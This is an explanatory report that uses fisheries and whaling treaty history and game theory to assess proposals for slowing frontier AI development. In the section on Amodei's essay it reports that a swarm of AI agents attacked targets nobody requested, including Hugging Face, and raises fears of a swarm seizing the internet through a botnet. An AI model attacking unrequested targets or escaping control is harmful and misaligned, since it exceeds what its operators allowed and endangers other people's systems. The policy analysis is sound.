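# Keeping Agreements to Slow AI: What Fisheries and Whaling Treaties Show

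## Why competitors agree to limits, and who sets them at sea

In a restraint agreement, competitors each accept a limit on an activity that would profit them individually. Fishing and whaling states have made many such agreements since the 1940s, and the records show which fleets kept to the limits, which found lawful ways round them, which cheated and which left. Some researchers and politicians now want a similar agreement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The competitors would be the companies that build these models and the states that host them. AI has almost no history of such agreements, so this report draws on the fishing and whaling record.

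Whaling is the clearest case. On the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, a whale belongs to nobody until a crew kills it. *The International Regulation of Whaling and Conservation of Whales*, a law dissertation by Louw, traces this to the doctrine of the freedom of the seas. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended the doctrine in the seventeenth century by arguing that the sea is too vast for anyone to own, though he acknowledged that fish might run out. A captain who spared a whale so that it could breed had no claim on the calf, and the next ship could take both.

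Every fleet lost when the whales ran out, but a fleet that held back alone left its whales to rivals. These incentives depleted whale stocks for centuries. Basque crews were hunting right whales in the Bay of Biscay by the eleventh century. They used up the coastal stock and by 1578 were working off Newfoundland. Dutch, British, German and French ships then hunted the bowheads off Greenland to near extinction. By the start of the twentieth century, Louw writes, only the Antarctic still had enough whales to support large fleets far from shore, and over the next sixty years whalers killed almost two million in the southern hemisphere.

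Under a joint limit, each fleet gives up part of its catch in return for the others doing the same, so that all of them still have whales to hunt in twenty years. A fleet benefits from the agreement only if the others keep to it, but when they do, it gains even more by quietly taking more than it agreed to. Defection means exceeding an agreed limit, openly or in secret, while others keep to it.

An AI company that stops alone is in much the same position as the captain. It gives up customers, staff and its lead, and a rival's models can still cause whatever danger it feared. But the shared loss is harder to see than in whaling, where whalers could watch their catches shrink from one season to the next. The harm that an AI limit would prevent is mostly a forecast, and the competitors disagree about how likely it is.

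### A year in a fisheries body

Most limits on high-seas fishing come from regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), treaty bodies through which states set rules for shared or high-seas fish stocks. Most of the roughly fifty regional fishery bodies can only give advice. *Regional fisheries management organizations and advisory bodies* (Løbach, Petersson and colleagues, 2020), a survey for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, describes 22 that can adopt binding rules. Their members include coastal states, states whose fleets travel long distances to fish, and states that import the catch.

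In a hypothetical yearly cycle, the RFMO's scientific committee gathers data on past catches, estimates how many fish remain, and advises that fleets can take between 80,000 and 100,000 tonnes this year without shrinking the stock. It gives a range because nobody can count fish directly. *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean*, a guide from Pew Charitable Trusts, an American charity that campaigns for stricter limits, attributes a good deal of overfishing to this uncertainty. According to the guide, uncertain advice leaves managers room for interpretation, and they tend to favor short-term economic interests.

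The member governments then meet to set the total allowable catch, the most fish that fleets may take from the stock in a season. Usually all of them must agree, though some decisions need only a majority. Unanimity gives the government that wants the highest number more bargaining power, since the others cannot adopt a limit without it. If they settle on 110,000 tonnes, a member that still dislikes the result can file a formal objection, which frees it from that decision while it stays in the organization.

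The members then divide the catch limit into national quotas. A state with a 40% share of the invented stock gets 44,000 tonnes, which it divides among its own ships. It also has to police those ships, because a ship's flag state, the country that registers it, has the main duty to control it on the high seas. The ships report their catches to the flag state, which reports a total to the RFMO. Members therefore get much of their information about a fleet's catch from the government that gains most if the fleet catches more.

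Suppose this fleet took 50,000 tonnes. The other members may learn of it the following year, when a compliance committee reviews each member's record. By then the fleet has sold the fish. The detection lag, which is the time between a violation and the point when other parties know of it and can respond, is about a season here. The committee can recommend consequences such as a smaller share of the fishing or trade restrictions, but Pew reports that penalties with a financial cost are rare. Most RFMOs prefer to offer training and technical help, often because members cannot supply enough information to show what went wrong. RFMOs also list vessels that persistently break the rules and bar those vessels from their fisheries.

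Some RFMOs have begun to replace yearly negotiations over catch limits with harvest strategies. Under a harvest strategy, members agree in advance on long-term goals for a stock and on what managers will do automatically if it falls short of them. Governments then argue about the rule once, before anyone knows whom next year's limit will hurt. Pew judges harvest strategies more effective over the long term, which is plausible, but Pew also advocates for them.

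### How the International Whaling Commission decides

Løbach and colleagues count the International Whaling Commission (IWC) among the 22, though its founders gave it an unusual design. Governments created it under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which they signed in Washington on 2 December 1946, after ad hoc agreements before the war had failed to halt the decline in whale numbers. They wanted to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them.

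The convention's fixed articles establish the Commission and its powers. An annex called the Schedule specifies which species whalers may hunt, in which seasons and waters, above what size, and how many. The IWC's *Report from the International Whaling Commission on progress relevant to the Resolution* (2025) describes the Schedule as integral to the convention, so its rules bind members as the treaty does. The Commission can rewrite the rules without negotiating a new treaty.

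Article III of the whaling convention (official text on GovInfo) gives each member government one vote. Ordinary business, including nonbinding resolutions, needs a simple majority of those voting, while changes to the Schedule need three-fourths. Any state may join, and its vote counts the same whether it has a large whaling fleet or no coast.

The three-quarters majority needed to change the Schedule explains a lot of the Commission's history. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, 57 governments had voting rights, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). If all 57 had voted on a change, it would have needed 43 votes in favor, and 15 against would have blocked it. Removing a rule requires the same majority, so a rule that was hard to adopt is just as hard to remove. In 1982 the Commission adopted its moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to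 seven, or 78% of the votes cast, with five abstentions. Had the abstentions counted, the share would have been 68% and the moratorium would have failed.

Article V restricts what the three-fourths majority can do. Changes to the Schedule must be based on scientific findings. The Commission may set a total catch, but it may not limit the number or nationality of factory ships (the large vessels that process whales at sea) or assign quotas to particular ships or shore stations, or to groups of them. An RFMO's members normally decide both how much to take and who takes it, but the whaling convention let the Commission decide only how much. When a total isn't divided into shares, whalers have an incentive to kill as many whales as they can before the season closes.

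Members can also escape limits lawfully, by objecting to a change in the Schedule or by licensing their own whalers to kill whales for scientific research. The Commission can do very little about members who break the rules, because it has no patrol ships, cannot fine anyone, and relies on each member's national law to put its decisions into effect. An arrangement like this lasts only as long as it is a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep, given how the others will respond, with no higher authority to compel it.

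### Whaling rules from 1946 to 2026

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) entered into force on 10 November 1948, according to its entry in ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. Louw covers the early decades, and most of the dates from 1979 to 2019 come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Governments sign the whaling convention in Washington. |
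| 1948–49 | The convention enters into force, and the Commission holds its first meeting. |
| 1949–72 | The Commission sets annual limits in "blue whale units", a measure that lumps species together, and sets them higher than its scientists advise. |
| 1979 | The Commission declares the Indian Ocean a whale sanctuary. |
| 1982 | Members vote for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union object. |
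| 1986 | The moratorium takes effect. |
| 1992 | Iceland leaves the Commission. |
| 1994 | The Commission creates the Southern Ocean sanctuary and endorses a formula for safe catch limits, for use if the moratorium ever ends. |
| 2002–06 | Iceland rejoins with an objection to the moratorium, then resumes commercial whaling. |
| 2007 | Talks on the inspection rules that would accompany the formula reach an impasse, and the formula stays unused. |
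| 2014 | The International Court of Justice rules against Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic. |
| 2019 | Japan leaves the Commission and hunts commercially in its own waters. |
| 2026 | The Commission meets in Hobart with the moratorium still in place. |

All 89 member governments attended the Hobart meeting, which ran from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day. A proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary also failed, as it had at several earlier meetings. Neither side can get the three-fourths majority it needs.

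Two members still hunt whales commercially. Norwegian crews killed 418 minke whales in the 2026 season, against a national quota of 1,641, according to the Czech news agency report *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (Ekolist.cz, 2026). In Iceland, a single company, Hvalur, caught 93 fin whales after returning to sea from a two-year pause and losing about 25 days to bad weather, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). Its quota was 150, but the licence reserved 34 of those for waters east of Iceland, too far away for the company to tow whales back to its station, so the usable quota was 116, according to Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026). The Icelandic government plans a law that could end the hunt, but Hvalur expects to outlast it because earlier attempts at a ban all failed, according to The Star's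 *Iceland's last whaling company shrugs off threat of permanent ban* (2026).

Japan whales outside the Commission. The Government of Japan's *Japan’s Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025* lists 143 Bryde's, 88 minke, 60 fin and 35 sei whales for calendar year 2025, 326 in all. The Commission allows aboriginal communities in Greenland, Russia, Alaska and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to hunt for subsistence. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, citing IWC data, reports that those hunts took 369 whales in 2023.

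The three commercial hunts took a total of 837 whales in their latest seasons. Whalers took nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### What an AI limit would count

An AI treaty needs something that can be counted, as whales are under a whaling treaty. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, often expressed as a total number of arithmetic operations. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can calculate that total. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.

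People fear a model's capability, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and tests on a finished model can miss things. Besides compute, AI depends on training data and clever methods, both of which can cross a border on a memory stick. Compute at the frontier requires buildings full of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. More training compute has also tended, over many years, to produce more capable models. A cap on AI development, which limits its scale or speed, can therefore use compute as its unit. So can a pause, which halts a defined part of development for a time, if the parties define that part as training runs above a certain size.

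In fishery terms, though, compute is a measure of effort, closer to boats and days at sea than to the catch. The same number of boats catches more each year as gear and skill improve, a problem fisheries managers call effort creep. AI developers likewise keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations.

### What competitors did, as distinct from what they signed

The number of countries that sign a treaty is poor evidence of whether its limits are kept. In the 1985/86 Antarctic season, the first under the moratorium, the legal limit for commercial whaling was zero. Japanese and Soviet fleets, whose governments had objected to the moratorium, killed 4,969 minke whales there that season, according to the IWC's *Total catches*. Yet the same record lists no blue whales from that season through 2022.

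Low catches can also be misleading, because they may have causes other than regulation. Norway's whalers took about a quarter of what their own government allowed in 2026, so something other than the quota held them back. Annual catches fell from 70,000 whales to 837, but according to Louw, many whaling nations quit after they had emptied the Antarctic of the great whales and whaling was no longer profitable. The moratorium may well have prevented a return as stocks recovered, which would be an achievement, but it did not cause the fleets that had already quit to stop whaling.

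An agreement works, at sea or in AI, if its rules change what competitors do. Judging this requires comparing their conduct with what they would probably have done without the rules. The evidence includes catches before and after, the behavior of fleets that never joined, and the profits that members visibly gave up. If an AI company promises not to train models above a size it had no plans to reach, the promise doesn't change its conduct.

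## What has been promised and proposed on slowing AI

No treaty limits how large a model an AI company may train or how quickly it may improve one. So far there are promises companies have made about their own conduct, an accord that six of them signed at the White House, a few understandings between the United States and China, and drafts that no government has adopted. The companies' own promises are the easiest to abandon, since a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, as one already has.

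### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. A whaling captain could have argued similarly that a rival would catch any whale he spared. Under the newer policy, Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model while it leads its rivals, but only until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead.

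Five months later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, many of them senior, described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

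The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but none of them committed to slowing anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed: regulatory capture (companies shaping the rules to suit themselves), virtue signaling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The last complaint does not account for the competitive pressure that the signers describe. It is stronger against the signers as a group, since they include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google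 and Meta, which together could slow most frontier AI development in the United States if the law let them agree to do it.

### Amodei's September essay

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked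 computers.

Amodei had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of that time. He argued that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He added that pacing does not mean halting training.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and evaluators have since started work there. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as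 far as they can verify compliance. The essay orders the possible agreements from narrow bans up to a full pause.

The second step would be a restraint agreement among companies. Amodei warned that some useful forms of it are legally challenging and would need government support. The obstacle is presumably competition law, which rivals usually break by agreeing to produce less, whatever their motives. Fishing fleets that share out a quota, by contrast, do so under their governments' authority.

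Other company heads have expressed some sympathy for slowing down. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to do so, according to a comment that the Google researcher Stephanie Chan attached to the July statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC on 29 September that his company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Outsiders can see a halted rollout, but when OpenAI doesn't train a model, they can't tell whether it ever planned to.

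### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, gave specific figures for Anthropic's restraint. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the delay, and *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts it at six weeks or more. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period "as an experiment". For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

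If Anthropic finishes such a model on 1 March, the wait means its researchers keep using the previous model to write their code and design their experiments until the middle of the month, instead of being able to switch to the new one the next day. The restriction covers only using the new model for that work, so the company can still test it, study its safety or sell it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would start as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The government could also block any release or internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most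 areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the rules.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much this would delay two milestones. It uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI development might unfold.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
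|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up while AI speeds its own development | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and the second row rests on assumptions that Lifland calls generous, but the figures still give a rough sense of scale. The six-week pretraining delay has an even smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by two or three days in the model, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects the model somewhat underestimates this effect.

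Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reached a harsher verdict with simpler arithmetic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days if research stopped during each wait, but it won't, because the older models remain in use. Lifland's model has different milestones, but its shorter delays suggest that Häggström's estimate was, if anything, generous to Anthropic.

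The promise may not have cost Anthropic much, either. Parekh notes, citing Reuters, that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors would normally have sold if they had expected the promise to reduce profits much. The better argument for the 14-day wait is that somebody has to try the method. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful as practice. It also gives an evaluator inside the company a definite rule to check.

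### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior officers of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which build frontier models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. Elon Musk signed for xAI.

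Each company made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The company will run internal controls that monitor its models, during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

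None of these steps limits how large a model a company may train or how soon it may train the next one. The six companies are like fishing fleets that agree to keep good logbooks and hire auditors but set no catch limit. The accord is voluntary and names no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He told reporters that the companies would be policing each other and that their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That risk gives a company some reason to avoid a public disaster, but little reason to forgo a profitable training run that will probably turn out fine.

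Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they signed, or had promised it before. To that extent, the accord did not change their conduct. The outside audits could still matter, because a later agreement that did set limits would need people inside the companies to check that the limits were kept. The signers acknowledged that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into law, but critics wanted the law immediately. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the reporters that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

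### Washington and Beijing

A few days before the accord, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, the first government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack, which would be valuable in a crisis. But the channel would do little to help check whether a country was keeping to a limit on AI, because it carries only what a government decides to report.

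The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

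According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement belongs near the bottom of Amodei's ladder because it restricts one use of AI and leaves both countries free to develop models as fast as they can. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim, but it deserves little weight. It is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks that day, and countries can neither comply with nor violate a guardrail that has no published number or test.

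The meeting did not resolve the dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big open disagreements, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that analysts see new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the truce. The United States is already trying to slow China's AI development by restricting what China can buy. Amodei wants his government to keep those controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Chinese negotiators may well ask why they should accept a further limit while those controls remain.

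### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit came in November 2025 from Aaron Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a treaty drafted article by article. They want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, until it can be done safely. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and no government has taken up the draft.

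The draft starts with training compute:

- Members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer could train a model under monitoring.
- Below 10^22, developers would be free to carry on.
- A separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 operations would apply to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a more capable or better-behaved one.

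The ten-thousand-chip run worked out earlier would be about thirty times the treaty's main ceiling. The treaty would therefore stop developers from building larger models but let people keep using existing ones.

Enforcing a ceiling on operations depends on knowing who has the chips. Under the draft, any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to sit in a facility that its government had declared and inspectors could monitor. Members would also track newly made chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations. A cheat who stayed under the registration limit could reach 10^22 in about 18 days, but a forbidden model would take so long that it would hardly be worth starting.

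The calculation fails if a cheating member can link many small groups of chips across the internet, or finds a method that gets the same capability from a tenth of the operations. The second danger is effort creep, and the draft responds by restricting improvements to the gear, which few fisheries managers would dare to do. Members would ban research that advances toward superintelligence, including work on more efficient training, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways to train across scattered chips. These bans are the most intrusive parts of the draft, and compliance is much harder to check than the number of chips because research can be done on a whiteboard.

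The United States and China would lead the coalition because together they host nearly all frontier development, and other states would join under the same limits. A technical body would define the thresholds in detail and oversee the monitoring. Members would keep AI chips from states that stayed out, and could take stronger measures against anyone who went ahead with dangerous development. Unlike the whaling convention, the draft includes an inspection system from the first day and a way to put pressure on outsiders. But its members would have to give up far more than the whaling states, which gave up only part of one declining industry. They would be limiting the growth of a technology in which their companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

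### Whether to slow down at all

The Trump administration's objection is that a leader has no reason to slow down. Trump describes AI as a race between the United States and China that only one can win. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology, and said he was reluctant to cooperate much with China "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" This makes sense if the first country to finish gets the prize and finishing first is safe, but it makes much less sense if the winner might lose control of what it has built, because being ahead would then only mean facing that danger sooner.

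Some critics, including Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also fear that an agreement would create a cartel that benefits the companies themselves. Agreeing on pace would spare the four or five largest developers an expensive race, and auditing rules that they can easily afford might keep a smaller company from catching up. Gomez competes with these developers, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but fishing quotas based on past catches favor established fleets in a similar way. The risk is greatest if the companies write the limits themselves, and smaller if a public agency sets them transparently.

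Others, including Lifland, think Amodei has asked for far too little. They disagree with him mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks a year or two of extra time would help greatly, while Lifland expects the work to take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the problem was solved. Domestic rules could achieve most of what is needed if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right they can't, and an agreement with China becomes close to indispensable.

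Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. He gives the Scher draft as one possible model. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project are more flexible about the order. *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be good to start with regulation at home, even though the group's long-term plan puts the international deal first.

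Häggström wants Anthropic to stop now, whatever its competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After the first essay he took Amodei to be proposing slowing to 50, and after the second he revised that to 85. Häggström's position is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and in November the writer Scott Alexander published a case against it.

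Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, took Häggström's side in that debate and attacked the idea behind Anthropic's case for staying in the race, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". On this theory, a successful company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy the practices to win them back. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the effect is real. But a leading company also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI sooner, as Amodei acknowledges, and Mowshowitz considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He thinks the safeguards that rivals copy are not good enough to make up for the added speed.

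## When holding back pays each side

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if both men want it. Part of the answer is the temptation to carry on while the others pause. Whether a competitor gives in to it depends on the payoffs, how soon the others find out, and how long everyone expects the contest to last.

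### Two fleets, season after season

Suppose two fleets share a fish stock and have agreed on quotas. Each season, each fleet either keeps to its quota or overfishes, with these profits in millions of dollars:

| | Fleet B keeps its quota | Fleet B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet A keeps its quota** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Fleet A overfishes** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

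Game theorists call the 5 the temptation (T), the 3 the reward (R) and the 1 the punishment (P). In a single season, a fleet earns more by overfishing whatever the other fleet does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other overfishes. In this situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, both fleets overfish and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3.

But the fleets will fish again next season. Suppose each keeps to its quota until it learns the other has cheated, and then overfishes every season after that. Let d be the weight a fleet gives to next season's profit compared with this season's. At d = 0.95, a dollar next season is worth 95 cents today, which is about what a 5% interest rate implies. Let k be the number of seasons a fleet can cheat before the other responds.

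- One dollar every season forever is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), so keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − d).
- A cheat earns T for k seasons and P in every season after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d).
- Restraint pays if R is at least T − d^k(T − P), or, rearranged, if **d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

With the profits in the table, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

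| Seasons before the other fleet responds (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Even a rather impatient fleet will keep the agreement if others respond to cheating within a season, but only a very patient one will if the response takes ten seasons. Some whaling fraud went unanswered for even longer because it stayed hidden for decades.

These figures assume that the fleets expect to go on fishing forever. If the contest might end in any given season, each fleet has to multiply d by the chance that it continues. For example, with d = 0.95, k = 4 and a 10% chance of ending each season, the effective weight is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Its fourth power is 0.53, so holding back is still slightly better than cheating. With a 20% chance of ending, the weight is 0.76 and its fourth power is 0.33, so cheating is better. The break-even chance is about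 11.5%. With d still at 0.95, holding back remains better with a lag of up to 13 seasons if the contest is sure to continue, four seasons if the chance of ending is 10%, and two if it is 20%.

If both fleets know which season will be the last, the agreement fails from the start. Neither can retaliate after the last season, so both cheat in it. Because both will cheat then anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

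Passing the test makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two fleets expect each other to cheat, both will, because neither gains by stopping alone. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes how a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, because they will live with the terms for longer. At d = 0.95, an extra $1 million a season is worth $20 million over the whole future, so a government may well hold out for several seasons to get it.

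### Fish as a shared investment

The profits in that table never change, but a real stock shrinks when fleets overfish it and grows when they let it rest. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two countries whose catches from a shared stock determine how many fish there will be next season. Each country plans ahead and knows that the other does too.

For example, take a stock that would settle at 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished. Suppose that next season's stock, as a fraction of that size, is the square root of the fraction left in the water this season. Suppose also that d is 0.95 and that each extra tonne is worth less to a country than the one before. The solution of the model then gives these long-run results:

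| | Stock at start of season | Share caught | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries follow a joint plan | 47,500 tonnes | 53% | 24,900 tonnes |
| Two countries, each for itself | 31,100 tonnes | 69% | 21,400 tonnes |
| Five countries, each for itself | 15,300 tonnes | 85% | 13,000 tonnes |

The two rival countries take a larger share of the fish stock than they would under a joint plan, and end up with a catch 14% smaller. A country that leaves a tonne of fish in the water gives up the whole tonne but gets only part of the resulting growth, because its rival catches the rest. With five countries, each gets a smaller part of that growth, and the total catch falls to about half of what a joint plan would yield.

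In this model the countries respond only to the size of the stock, so no country punishes another. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982), a working paper from the California Institute of Technology, added retaliation. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out when threats of retaliation can support the best joint plan. He also considered the problem that, once both fleets are stuck at 1, each would gain from forgiving the cheat and going back to 3. If everyone expects forgiveness, the threat deters nobody, so a punishment is credible only if the injured side would rather carry it out than negotiate it away.

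Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in 1973 that even a sole owner with no rivals may earn the most by destroying the entire stock. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 whales are worth $10,000 each and that the population can replace 2% of its number a year. Hunting sustainably brings in 2,000 whales, or $20 million, every year. Killing all of them brings in $1 billion, which earns $50 million a year in a bank at 5%. The owner makes more by killing them all because money in the bank grows faster than the whale population.

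Prices and hunting costs complicate this, since a billion dollars' worth of whale oil would flood the market and the last whales are expensive to find. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) allows for benefits that aren't proportional to the catch. It finds that extinction is still the most profitable course when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the stock starts small. Whalers who have already depleted a stock may therefore have the least financial reason to spare what is left. Better inspection can't fix this, because the whalers would choose to wipe out the stock even if they trusted each other completely.

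### Why big treaties tend to ask for little

A treaty with more than two members also has to give each country a reason to join. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that self-enforcing treaties achieve little. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, he predicted that either many countries join such a treaty and promise very little, or a few join and promise a lot.

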